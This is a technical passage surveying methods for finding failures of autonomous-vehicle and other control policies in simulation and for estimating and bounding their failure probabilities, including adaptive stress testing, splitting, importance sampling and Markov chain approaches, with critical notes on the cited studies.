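The paper concludes that deep reinforcement learning needs less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search needs. But this comparison multiplies the average number of steps for tree search by 100, to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. Without that factor, deep reinforcement learning took a sixth as many steps as tree search in the first situation and a sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second. The paper also counts steps for tree search only until it first finds a collision, but counts steps for deep reinforcement learning until the network's solution converges.

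Deep learning found the higher reward in all three situations, but the reward is only a rough substitute for likelihood. Fifty steps with an error of 0.1 standard deviations lower the reward by 4.8 points but the Gaussian log-likelihood by only 0.25. This puts tree search at a disadvantage, because it draws its disturbances from random seeds and cannot set the sensor noise to exactly zero. When the researchers removed the noise from its paths, the rewards rose to −71, −15 and −104, still below those of deep learning. The same formula penalises large disturbances too little, as does the Mahalanobis penalty that Koren and colleagues used in 2020. Neither search was therefore looking for the most likely failure under the stated model.

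### Collisions that were not the car's fault

In the first and third situations, a pedestrian turned into the car's path, so an engineer could learn little from the collision. In the second, the pedestrian walked almost straight into the road, and the car reacted too late because it had ignored everyone beyond the kerb. This is a real fault, and the remedy is to extend the area the policy monitors.

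Direct simulation would probably have found this fault too. The collision needed hardly any disturbance, and tree search found a collision after 18,500 steps, or a few hundred episodes.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) changes the reward in two ways. The first change favours collisions that follow improper behaviour by the car, as defined by responsibility-sensitive safety, a mathematical model of safe driving. The second favours failures that differ from those already found. In a test with pedestrians, the new rewards led to more relevant failures than the original reward.

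With either change, the path with the highest reward may no longer be the most likely failure. An engineer who cares only about collisions for which the car is responsible can instead define failure as such a collision, as the 2018 paper suggested. Likelihood then still ranks the failures correctly. An engineer who wants a failure probability has to redefine failure this way anyway, since a probability requires a definite event.

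The share of blameless collisions can be large. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) collected figures from studies of several other test-generation methods.

| How the other vehicles behaved or the test began | Collisions | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speeds from random starting positions | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer, a search program | 192 | 79% |
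| DriveFuzz, another search program | 31 | 32% |
| Other vehicles trained by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 6% to 37% |
| Random starts in the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 24% |

Repeated failures inflate such counts further. Another program, DoppelTest, produced 52 collisions in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from these only in objects that did not affect how the tested car drove. A count of collisions is therefore a poor measure of how many faults a policy has, even when the car is to blame for all of them.

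### Searches without a miss distance

In the 2018 reward, bringing the pedestrian one metre closer was worth 1,000 points, while the penalties for unlikely disturbances totalled at most 161 points over a whole collision path. The distance term therefore dominated the search until it found a collision. Without that term, the only signal before the first collision is the penalty, which trains the adversary not to disturb the pedestrian.

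*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* tested Go-Explore as a way around this problem in 2020, again with a car and a pedestrian crossing the road. Go-Explore found failures without the distance term in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. Distance is easy to define for a pedestrian, so this result matters mostly for failures with no obvious measure of how close the system is to failing.

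Another obstacle is the time a search takes in a detailed simulator. The 800,000 steps of the pedestrian test correspond to at least 8,000 episodes, which would take more than four days at the truck simulator's 47 seconds per episode. An engineer can search a simplified simulator first and replay the disturbances in the detailed one. If the policy no longer fails in the detailed simulator, the backward algorithm can still use the path from the simplified one as its starting point. This approach saves time only if the failure can occur in both simulators, and a simulator without camera images, for example, cannot reproduce a failure caused by sunlight in the camera.

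### A failure probability for openpilot

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested openpilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system, in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. Sunlight was one of the main causes of failure. In each episode, openpilot shares a stretch of highway with five other vehicles for up to ten seconds. The score is the lowest time to collision during the episode, and a value below 0.1 seconds counts as a failure, so failures include some extremely close misses.

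Each episode depends on 426 random numbers. Four set the weather, and 18 set the starting positions and speeds of the six vehicles. The remaining 404 are weights in a neural network that imitates human drivers and controls the five vehicles other than the one being tested. The simulator draws all these numbers before the episode begins, so splitting an episode by branching it partway through would only produce identical copies.

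The method that Norden and colleagues call adaptive multilevel splitting sets its levels from the sample, but it makes new trajectories with a Markov chain over the whole vector, as subset simulation does. They describe the estimate as unbiased, citing the theory of the idealised case, but it may have the same small bias as subset simulation.

The estimated failure probability was about one in 10,000 episodes. At 20 metres per second, a ten-second episode covers 200 metres, so this is one failure in about 1,250 miles. The researchers ran splitting seven times with 450 initial trajectories and compared it with direct simulation using the same number of episodes. Splitting reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten for the failure event. Direct simulation was more efficient for events with a probability above about one in a thousand.

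A tenfold reduction is useful, but with an ideal score and independent replacements, AMS would reduce the variance by a factor of about 100 at this probability. The hundredfold saving that the paper claims as its main result comes from a second stage, which uses the output of the first to learn to sample failures. The reference value has a relative error of roughly 25%, because it came from about 160,000 direct simulations, which would contain only about 16 failures.

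The simulated rate of one failure in 1,250 miles is not a reliable estimate of openpilot's accident rate on the road. CARLA had no radar model at the time, although most cars with openpilot used radar to help detect other vehicles. The simulation also left out the system that disengages openpilot when the driver stops paying attention. The assumed weather matters even more, because many of the failures involved heavy rain or direct sunlight, and a different climate would give a different failure probability. Under the paper's formulas, it rains in about 42% of episodes, and the sun is equally likely to be at any height between the horizon and directly overhead. An engineer could estimate the failure probability separately for each kind of weather and weight the results by how often each occurs.

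In one failure, the sun blinded the camera while openpilot was following another car. The perception software correctly assigned a large uncertainty to the other car's position, but its best estimate moved forward. The planner used that estimate without leaving extra room for the uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Testing either component separately could have missed this fault, because neither failed completely on its own.

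### Smooth levels in place of hard ones

A hard level keeps every trajectory above a threshold and discards the rest. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace it with a weight that falls gradually as trajectories get safer. Let $x$ be the vector of random inputs, $\rho_0(x)$ its density under the disturbance model and $f(x)$ a safety margin, with failure when $f(x)\le\gamma$. Stage $k$ draws its samples in proportion to

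$$\rho_k(x)=\rho_0(x)\,e^{-\beta_k\max\{f(x)-\gamma,\,0\}}.$$

With $\beta_0=0$, this is the disturbance model. As $\beta_k$ grows, safe trajectories lose weight while failures keep theirs, and the samples approach the failure distribution. The program sets each $\beta_k$ using the current samples, much as AMS sets its levels.

The danger walk shows how strongly one such weight can affect the distribution. Let the safety margin be the number of levels between a trajectory's highest point and 20, and let $\beta=\ln 2$. Each level short of failure then halves the weight, so a trajectory that peaked at level 12 has a weight of 1/256. Higher peaks are rarer, but their larger weights almost exactly offset this, so each peak from 5 to 19 has a share of about 4% in the weighted distribution. Failures make up 8.5% of that distribution, instead of one in a million. The average weight under the disturbance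 model is $1.13\times10^{-5}$, and multiplying it by 8.5% recovers the failure probability of $9.5\times10^{-7}$.

In a real problem the average weight is also tiny, so the method builds it up from stage to stage. If $Z_k$ is the total weight at stage $k$, bridge sampling estimates the ratio of neighbouring totals from the samples of both stages:

$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\big[\sqrt{\rho_k/\rho_{k-1}}\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}/\rho_k}\,\big]}.$$

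The estimate is more accurate when the two distributions overlap more. A neural network therefore learns to transform the samples of each stage to resemble a standard Gaussian, which increases the overlap between neighbouring stages.

Smooth weights also let the Markov chain use the gradient of the safety margin to move towards danger, whereas hard levels give it no direction. This requires the simulator to supply gradients or the engineer to approximate them with a fitted model.

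Sinha and colleagues tested the method on an artificial function and three kinds of control task:

- In MountainCar, a neural network must drive a car up a hill. Other researchers had formally proved that it succeeds from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed.
- In the rocket task, a control program must land a rocket within 15 metres of the centre of a pad in gusty wind. They tested two rocket designs.
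- In CarRacing, a policy drives around a random track using only images. They tested two learned policies, AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer, and counted a very low total reward as a failure.

Each method was allowed the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the task. The splitting method used a Markov chain, like the one in the openpilot test. The table gives relative errors from ten trials. For the racing policies, these errors include only the spread of the estimates.

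| Task | Random inputs | Failure probability | Direct simulation | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function | 2 | $3.6\times10^{-6}$ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 2 | $1.6\times10^{-5}$ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | $2.3\times10^{-5}$ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 24 | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
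| WorldModelRacer | 24 | $9.5\times10^{-6}$ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error on every task. Most of the improvement on the difficult tasks came from reshaping the samples with the neural network rather than from the smooth weights. Without the network, the method did worse than splitting on the artificial function and Rocket 2, and only slightly better on the racing policies (95% and 89%).

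Ten trials are too few to measure these errors precisely. In MountainCar, splitting probably did about as well as direct simulation, although its measured error was higher. With 100,000 runs and a failure probability of $1.6\times10^{-5}$, the formula for direct simulation gives a relative error of 79%, so its measured error of 49% was lucky. Even so, splitting's extra complexity gained nothing. Sinha and colleagues explain that the failure region has a very irregular shape, which a Markov chain has difficulty exploring.

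The racing task gives the best reason for estimating failure probabilities. The two policies had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, so an engineer who compared only the averages would have no reason to prefer either. But in two million direct simulations each, AttentionAgentRacer failed about 50 times and WorldModelRacer about 19, a difference too large to be due to chance. However, at up to a minute per simulation, each set could take almost four years to run on one machine.

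The formal proof for the MountainCar controller covered only cars that start at rest. With a tiny random starting speed, the verified controller failed about 16 times in a million.

### What a carmaker uses

Engineers had tried subset simulation on lane changes by 2018, and at least one large carmaker now uses such methods. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at an unnamed car company to assess 17 research papers on testing driving systems. Two of the authors work at Volvo Cars. In one of the assessed papers, Ji and colleagues (2025) learn a distribution of car-following scenarios from recorded traffic. They then apply subset simulation to a driving system that they treat as a black box, using an adaptive Markov chain to generate the more dangerous scenarios.

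The practitioners said their company already used similar techniques, but they saw the large number of scenario dimensions as a key limitation. The experiments above suggest that the number of inputs is only part of the problem. Splitting worked well on the rockets, which had 100 random inputs, and reduced the variance for openpilot, which had 426, but it gave no improvement on MountainCar, which had two. The shape of the failure region and the quality of the score seem to affect the sampling more than the number of inputs does.

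High dimensions also cause a difficulty before sampling begins. Engineers must learn from traffic data how all the inputs vary together, including how one driver's speed depends on the distance to the next car. The practitioners noted about another paper that a statistical model of scenarios has to capture such complex correlations.

The company's simulation tools were another obstacle because many of its scenarios were recordings of real drives, which engineers could not modify as freely as subset simulation and stress testing require. Among the reinforcement learning methods, the practitioners welcomed one that coordinates several surrounding vehicles but doubted that two others produced realistic scenarios. They thought a pedestrian trained to cause collisions could add useful cases, though the company did not use one. Song and colleagues studied only one company, so other carmakers may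 differ.

The driving policy can also make testing harder. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most lacked two properties that testers often assume. The first is that a policy which passes a hard test also passes easier ones. When a policy lacks this property, its failures can lie in isolated pockets among the easy scenarios, and a Markov chain that makes small changes to the scenario may never find them.

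The second property is that a policy which completes a manoeuvre from one state can also complete it from every state along the way. This matters for splitting because an autopilot restarted partway through a manoeuvre may behave differently unless the checkpoint includes the autopilot's memory.

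## From found failures to a failure probability

A search such as adaptive stress testing returns a failing trajectory and its likelihood, but an engineer deciding whether to release a policy usually wants the failure probability, which the likelihood of one trajectory cannot replace. A found failure does show where failures occur, and several research groups have used this information to simulate failures more often and then correct the probability estimate for the oversampling.

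### The share of the most likely path

On the danger walk, the most likely failure path is the straight climb, but its probability of $(1/3)^{19}$ is only 0.09% of the failure probability. Each slip adds one fall and one extra rise to a path, which multiplies the path's probability by $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac29$. At first, the number of paths grows faster than the probability of each one shrinks, so the 188 paths with two slips make up 0.84% of the failure probability, more than twice as much as the 18 paths with one slip. The average failure takes 51 steps and includes 16 slips. Any single path with 16 slips is about 28 billion times less likely than the straight climb, but there are so many of these paths that most failures are long climbs like these.

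A perfect search can therefore direct an engineer to the wrong fault. Suppose the danger level can also jump straight from 1 to 20 at the first step, with probability $10^{-9}$. This jump is slightly more likely than the straight climb, which makes it the most likely failing path, so adaptive stress testing should report it. Repairing it would reduce the failure probability by only 0.1%. Similarly, a truck's most likely collision might need one exact combination of sensor errors, while many other combinations, each slightly less likely, together cause nearly all the collisions.

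### The failure distribution and importance weights

Let $d(\tau)=\prod_t d(x_t\mid s_t)$ be the likelihood of a trajectory under the disturbance model. The failure distribution keeps only the trajectories that fail and rescales their likelihoods so that they add up to 1:

$$f(\tau)=\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\tau\in F\}\,d(\tau)}{p}.$$

A program that could draw from $f$ would produce every kind of failure in its true proportion. It could also estimate $p$ by importance sampling, which draws trajectories from a different distribution $q$ and gives each one the weight $w(\tau)=d(\tau)/q(\tau)$:

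$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}\{\tau_i\in F\}\,w(\tau_i).$$

If $q$ produces a certain failure a thousand times more often than the disturbance model does, that failure's weight is 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure that can occur under the disturbance model. When $q$ is the failure distribution $f$, every weight equals $d(\tau)/f(\tau)=p$, so the variance is zero and a single trajectory gives the exact answer. But computing that weight requires $p$, the quantity being estimated, so practical methods have to approximate $f$.

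The table shows how much the choice of $q$ matters on the danger walk.

| Chance of a rise at each step | Trajectories that fail | Estimate from 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (the disturbance model) | one in a million | almost always zero |
| 2/3 | 50% | relative error of 3% |
| 0.99 | 99% | typically 25 to 80 times too low |

When the chance is set to 2/3, all failing paths have the same weight, $2^{-19}$, because the weights of a slip and its extra rise cancel. A hundred trajectories, or about 2,700 simulation steps, are then enough for a 10% error, compared with 530,000 steps for splitting at every level.

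With a chance of 0.99, nearly every trajectory fails, but nearly all are straight climbs or have a single slip. The trajectories that contribute most of $p$ are almost absent from the sample. They would have enormous weights if they appeared, and the true variance of the estimate is infinite. A high failure rate therefore doesn't show that a sampler is suitable for estimating $p$.

### Maximum and expectation

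An adversary trained by adaptive stress testing learns how likely the best continuation from each state is. Leaving aside the bonus and the miss distance, this value satisfies

$$m(s)=\max_x\, d(x\mid s)\,m(s'),$$

while the committor satisfies the same equation with a sum in place of the maximum:

$$h(s)=\sum_x d(x\mid s)\,h(s').$$

Both $m$ and the committor equal 1 at failure and 0 at a safe end. On the danger walk, $m(i)=(1/3)^{20-i}$. The committor is 1.5 times as large as $m$ at level 19, 58 times as large at level 10 and 1,108 times as large at the start. The ratio grows with the distance to failure because the number of possible paths does too.

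The two functions rank the levels of the danger walk in the same order, but they can disagree in other problems. Suppose one state leads to failure by a single path with probability 0.01, and another by 100 different paths with probability 0.001 each. The maximum path probability is ten times higher for the first state, although the second is ten times as likely to end in failure.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, prove that the committor leads directly to the failure distribution. At each step, the program draws the disturbance $x$ with probability

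$$q(x\mid s)=\frac{d(x\mid s)\,h(s')}{h(s)}.$$

When we multiply these factors along a failing path, each $h$ in a numerator cancels with the one in the next denominator, leaving $d(\tau)/h(s_0)$. This equals $f(\tau)$ because $h(s_0)=p$. On the danger walk, this rule gives a rise a probability of 1 at level 1 and 7/9 at level 2, falling towards 2/3 at higher levels.

Using $m$ in place of $h$ raises that chance to 9/11 at every level above the first. All trajectories still fail, but with five slips on average instead of 16. The variance is again infinite, so even a perfectly trained adversary is not a reliable sampler for this purpose.

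### Committors for driving scenes

Corso and colleagues computed approximate committors for a car making a left turn across traffic that has the right of way. Every 0.18 seconds, another driver may brake, accelerate, switch a turn signal on or off, or change the intention to turn. The disturbance model gives a 97.6% chance that none of these happens. Dividing each car's position and speed into 15 values gives 900 states per car, or 810,000 for two cars. That is few enough for dynamic programming, which starts from the collisions and works backwards through the states that can lead to them.

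Five cars would have about $6\times10^{14}$ joint states. Corso and colleagues therefore solved four two-car problems, each with the tested car and one other, and trained a neural network on the full simulation to combine the four committors. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Source of the disturbances | Two cars | Five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance model | 0.8% | 0.11% |
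| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Approximate committor | 16.7% | 22.2% |

With an exact committor, every episode would end in a collision if one was possible from its starting situation. The rates of 17% and 22% therefore suggest that the approximation was rough, although some starting situations may not have allowed a collision.

Corso and colleagues found a set of failures. In one, a driver signals a turn but continues straight, so the tested car pulls out too early. They left estimating the failure probability to future work, but importance weights would provide an estimate. To keep the five-car problem manageable, they let only one driver deviate at a time, which reduced the possible disturbances per step from 2,401 to 28. Their samples therefore cannot include collisions that require two drivers to deviate in the same 0.18-second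 step, and weighting the samples cannot account for those collisions.

### Sampling around a learned adversary

Most simulators have too many states for dynamic programming. Lipkis and Agogino used reinforcement learning instead and then sampled around the adversary's choices. At each step, the program draws a disturbance from the disturbance model and, with probability 95%, adds the adversary's preferred disturbance to it. The weights correct for this shift, so the method produces a set of failures and a failure probability.

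In a 2023 test, a small aircraft approaches a runway in gusty wind without correcting its course, and it fails if it lands too far left or right. The system is simple enough to calculate the failure probability exactly, and it is $4.0\times10^{-13}$. After 25,000 training episodes and ten million sampled ones, the estimate was $3.3\times10^{-13}$, with a standard deviation of $1.4\times10^{-13}$. Direct simulation would need about 20 trillion episodes for the same accuracy.

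Lipkis and Agogino warn that partly trained adversaries consistently underestimated the failure probability. If the adversary had learned only to push the aircraft left, for example, most runs would have given about half the true probability, and the spread of the weights would not have revealed the error. Even a perfect adversary learns only the more likely failure from each starting position. This caused no problem in the runway test because when an aircraft that starts left of the centre line fails, it almost never fails on the right.

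Long episodes are harder because the weight is a product with one factor per step, and small mismatches between $q$ and $f$ multiply. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) limits this effect by changing as little as possible. Its disturbance model, derived from recorded traffic, describes the manoeuvres of surrounding cars. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous car makes a hostile manoeuvre. All other cars follow the disturbance model, so their factors in the weight equal 1.

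Most driving contains nothing useful for training such a network. Feng and colleagues therefore delete the uncritical steps and join the remaining ones, which removed 99.8% of the steps in a two-lane test with 400-metre episodes. The network's reward is based on the variance of the estimate rather than the number of crashes.

The trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of episodes, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash rate agreed with the $1.58\times10^{-7}$ estimated from 234 million direct simulations, which contained about 37 crashes. The method needed 91,000 episodes on average to obtain a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%, while direct simulation needed 190 million. The weights also gave the frequencies of different types of crash.

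When the network trained on episodes from its own current policy, the raw crash rate rose, but the weighted estimate was too low. The reward penalises crashes that have large weights, and a network that learns only from its own episodes can avoid the penalty by rarely producing such crashes, even if they make up much of the true crash rate. Feng and colleagues solved this problem by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

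Further tests used a real car driving among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The interval reached ±30% after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. However, a type of crash that the trained traffic produced once in 1,000 tests would probably be missing from both sets of results.

### Failures of weaker agents

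A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually fails often early in training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues used weaker early versions of the policy to train a model that predicts the chance of failure from each starting situation. They then tested the final policy mostly in situations where the predicted chance was high.

Let $g(x)$ be the chance of failure from situation $x$. The variance of the weighted estimate depends on the integral of $d(x)^2g(x)/q(x)$ over all situations, which is smallest when $q$ is proportional to $d(x)\sqrt{g(x)}$. A situation that always fails should therefore get ten times as many tests as an equally common one that fails 1% of the time, although it fails a hundred times as often. The square root matters because the outcome is still partly random once the starting situation is fixed. If the situation determined the outcome,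 $g$ would be 0 or 1 and the rule would give the failure distribution.

Uesato and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. They report that direct simulation can miss a policy's failures entirely, sometimes even when it uses as much computation as training did. Their method was several orders of magnitude faster, both at finding failures and at estimating how often they occur. Estimating the failure rate is harder than finding one failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover all the important kinds of failure.

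If the final policy fails in a way that the weaker versions didn't, the predictor may rate the situations that cause this failure as safe. The program then rarely tests them, and the estimate is usually too low. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* discusses falling back on direct simulation when the predictor is poor. The method also needs a policy with a training history, which a rule-based system such as TCAS doesn't have.

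### Markov chains that start from a failure

Another way to sample from the failure distribution is to change a failing trajectory repeatedly and reject changes that make it safe. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) did this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses gradients to propose large but plausible changes. The simulator and the policy must both be differentiable, which rules out most compiled commercial software. They also replaced the hard failure condition with a smooth penalty on the miss distance, because the hard condition provides no gradient in the safe region.

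On a pendulum balanced by a neural network, 98% of the method's 10,000 samples were failures. Generating the samples took 22 minutes, while direct simulation found 30 failures in two minutes. For a car approaching a pedestrian, the method found some collisions caused by sensor noise and others in which the pedestrian changed course. Both comparison methods found only collisions caused by sensor noise.

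The output is a set of failures, with no estimate of the failure probability. The proportion of each kind of failure in the set can also be wrong, because a single chain may stay with one kind. Delecki and colleagues therefore ran 10 to 30 chains from different starting points. Even then, if six of ten chains settle on the same kind of failure, that kind makes up 60% of the samples, whatever its true share of the failure probability.

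Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, start their chains from a failure that adaptive stress testing has found. They also obtain a probability by moving gradually from the disturbance model to the failure distribution. Let $\delta$ be a trajectory's miss distance, which is zero if it fails, and give each trajectory the weight $e^{-b\delta}$, as Sinha and colleagues did with their safety margin. The average weight is 1 when $b=0$ and approaches $p$ as $b$ grows, because only failures keep their weight. The logarithm of this average falls at a rate equal to the mean miss distance in the weighted distribution, so

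$$\ln p=-\int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}_b[\delta]\,db.$$

The Markov chains give the mean miss distance for different values of $b$. On the danger walk, with $\delta$ measured in levels, the area under the curve of mean miss distance against $b$ is 13.86.

In one test, a drone with a broken controller had to avoid dropping more than 15 metres in five steps of random wind. The true $\ln p$ was $-25.34$. After 100,000 search episodes and ten million chain steps, the estimate was $-25.48$, with a standard error of 0.575. The estimated probability was only 13% too low, but its 95% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate.

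Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates of $\ln p$ were on average 0.7 standard errors too high, which errs towards caution. One likely cause is that the program picks $b$ by drawing a random number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Values of $\theta$ near zero receive a factor of $1/(\theta\ln^2\theta)$, which makes the variance infinite in theory. These values produce strongly negative terms, but they are so rare that most runs miss them. Integrating over a fixed grid of $b$ values would avoid the problem.

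In their other test, a sign error in a hovering drone's controller left it without corrections along the diagonals of its permitted square. Direct simulation with the same number of trials found no failures, while the chains produced many. Lipkis and Agogino did not report a probability for this case. The drone can escape along four diagonal corridors, and small changes to a trajectory rarely move it from one corridor to another, so the starting failures need to include some from each.

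Such omissions are easy to overlook on a log scale. If the chains missed a region containing half the failure probability, the estimate of $\ln p$ would be only 0.69 too low, barely more than the standard error in the first test.

### Protection against missed failures

An engineer can limit the error from a poor adversary by drawing some complete trajectories from the unchanged disturbance model. If these make up 10% of the sample, $q(\tau)$ is at least $0.1\,d(\tau)$, so no weight exceeds 10. The estimate is then at least as accurate as direct simulation with a tenth as many trajectories.

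The whole trajectory must be drawn from the disturbance model. Lipkis and Agogino instead decided at each step whether to shift the disturbance, with a 5% chance of leaving it unshifted. Each step can then multiply the weight by at most 20, but over ten steps the weight can still reach $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$.

Limiting the weights does not reveal a kind of failure that the search has missed. If that kind has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the adversary never produces it, a sample in which 10% of the trajectories are ordinary contains it about once in ten million trajectories. A run of 100,000 trajectories has a 99% chance of missing it, and the confidence interval would then reflect only the failures the adversary can produce. Lipkis and Agogino therefore suggest taking the upper limit from a separate direct simulation, even if it produces no failures, because its bound does not depend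 on what the adversary has learned.

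## From an estimate to a bound on the failure probability

Someone who has to approve a policy usually wants a bound, such as "this policy's failure probability is below $b$ with 95% confidence". An estimate below $b$ is not enough, because it may be too low. The claim depends on five premises:

1. The sampling error is bounded, so that a limit computed from the trajectories is too low in at most 5% of repeated tests.
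2. The sampling did not miss any important kind of failure.
3. The simulator responds to disturbances as the real system would.
4. The disturbance model gives each disturbance its real probability.
5. The policy in use is the policy that the engineer tested.

The 95% does not account for the chance that the simulator or the disturbance model is wrong. Running more trajectories reduces the sampling error but does not correct errors in either model.

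### The interval for ideal adaptive splitting

In ideal AMS with one particle discarded per round, the number of rounds $K$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $-N\ln p$. A policy that fails more often takes fewer rounds. An upper bound on $p$ therefore comes from the smallest mean, $\lambda_L$, that is still compatible with the observed $K$. We choose $\lambda_L$ so that a Poisson variable with this mean would reach $K$ or more only 5% of the time. For large counts,

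$$\lambda_L\approx K-1.645\sqrt K,\qquad p_U=e^{-\lambda_L/N}.$$

Suppose a run with $N=1{,}000$ takes $K=13{,}863$ rounds. The estimate is $0.999^{13863}$, or about $9.5\times10^{-7}$. The square root of $K$ is about 118, so $\lambda_L$ is about 13,670 and the 95% upper bound is $e^{-13.67}$, or about $1.16\times10^{-6}$. The estimate is below one in a million but the upper bound is above it, so this run would not support a claim that the failure probability is below one in a million.

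Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, gives a two-sided version of the interval, which for this run extends from $7.5\times10^{-7}$ to $1.19\times10^{-6}$. He also shows how to combine independent runs. If $R$ runs with $N$ particles each take $M$ rounds in total, then $M$ is again a Poisson variable, and the pooled estimate is

$$\hat p=\Big(1-\frac{1}{RN}\Big)^{M}.$$

Pooling a hundred runs of ten particles each gives a relative error of 11.8%, the same as one run with 1,000 particles. Averaging the hundred estimates instead gives 17.3%, but the average is unbiased for any score, while the pooled estimate is unbiased only in the ideal case.

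### Correlated samples and imperfect scores

The Poisson interval assumes that replacements are independent, which they are not when the score is imperfect. In Bréhier and Lelièvre's rarest case, the variance was about 380 times the ideal value, so the ideal formula would have understated the relative error by a factor of about 19.

Markov chains also produce dependent replacements. Walter reduces this dependence by taking 20 steps of a chain for each replacement and keeping only the last trajectory. Each step simulates an episode, so the run above would need about 277,000 episodes instead of 13,900, which would take five months on one machine with the truck simulator.

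An engineer can test the Poisson assumption by repeating the run. The variance of a Poisson variable equals its mean, so the number of rounds should vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 118. Walter applied chi-squared tests to the counts in his examples and found good agreement even with few particles. If the standard deviation were 350, the relative error would be about 35%, and the upper bound from one run would have to be about 1.8 times the estimate instead of 1.2 times.

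It is safer to use the spread of several complete runs, as with fixed levels. With ten runs, the usual upper bound is the average plus 1.83 times the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$. This requires only that the runs are independent and their average is roughly normally distributed.

### Runs that agree on a wrong answer

The average is not roughly normal if rare, very large estimates contribute much of the expected value. Most sets of ten runs contain none of these estimates, so both the average and the spread are too low. The hidden fault on the danger walk was an extreme case, in which 20 runs usually all gave estimates near half the true probability.

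Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that importance sampling can fail in the same way. In their example, the input is a standard Gaussian, failure occurs when it is above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, and the sampler is a Gaussian centred on $\gamma$. With $\gamma=5$ and $k=0.9$, the true failure probability is $3.7\times10^{-6}$, and more than 90% of it comes from the lower region. The sampler reaches that region about once in $10^{21}$ draws. Ten thousand draws would therefore give an estimate of about $2.9\times10^{-7}$, about a thirteenth of the true value, with an apparent relative error of only 2.4%.

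Comparing runs with different scores is a better check, but two distance-based scores would both overlook a frozen sensor.

### What failure-free direct simulation covers

Direct simulation needs no separate assumption about missed failures. If $N$ independent runs contain no failure, the bound of $3/N$ applies to the total probability of all failures in the simulator, including kinds nobody has thought of. The bound needs no score and does not assume that similar situations have similar outcomes. Most of the autopilots Li and colleagues tested would violate that assumption.

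If none of the 1,000 initial trajectories in an AMS run fails, they give an upper bound of 0.003 on the failure probability, regardless of the score. The splitting bound of $1.16\times10^{-6}$ is about 2,600 times lower, but it assumes that the score leads the particles along every important route to failure. An engineer could report both bounds to show how much of the claim depends on the score.

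### The Bayesian treatment of subset simulation

Zuev and colleagues replace the single estimate from subset simulation with a probability distribution for $p$. They start with a uniform prior for each conditional probability. If $n_j$ of $N$ trajectories pass level $j$, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters $n_j+1$ and $N-n_j+1$. The failure probability $p$ is the product of these conditional probabilities. They approximate the distribution of $p$ by a beta distribution with the same mean and variance, and its 95th percentile is an upper bound on $p$. An engineer can also use the distribution to calculate the expected cost of failures.

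The update's weakness is that it treats the trajectories in a Markov chain as independent. The table compares the resulting relative spread with the spread of the estimates over 50 repeated runs.

| Problem | Samples per level | Spread from the Bayesian distribution | Spread over 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat failure boundary, 1,000 inputs | 1,000 | 16% | 28% |
| Steel frame in an earthquake | 500 | 19% | 30% |
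| Steel frame in an earthquake | 1,000 | 13% | 20% |
| Steel frame in an earthquake | 2,000 | 9.5% | 13% |

For the flat boundary, a nominal 95% upper bound would be too low about 17% of the time instead of 5%. Zuev and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is generally too narrow. One could widen it by dividing the counts at each Markov chain level by $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the correlation factor. But corrections of this kind don't account for a failure region that the chains never visited.

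### Upper bounds from deep importance sampling

Arief and colleagues address the missed region directly. They estimate the probability of a set that is certain to contain all the failures, so the expected result is at least $p$. Their method has two stages:

1. Collect inputs with any search or splitting method, and label each one as safe or failing. Train a neural network to separate the two groups, then lower its threshold until every input it calls safe lies in a region that the labelled data prove to be safe.
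2. Treat everything else as failure, and estimate its probability by importance sampling. The sampler is a mixture centred on the locally most likely points of this enlarged set, so that it covers every part.

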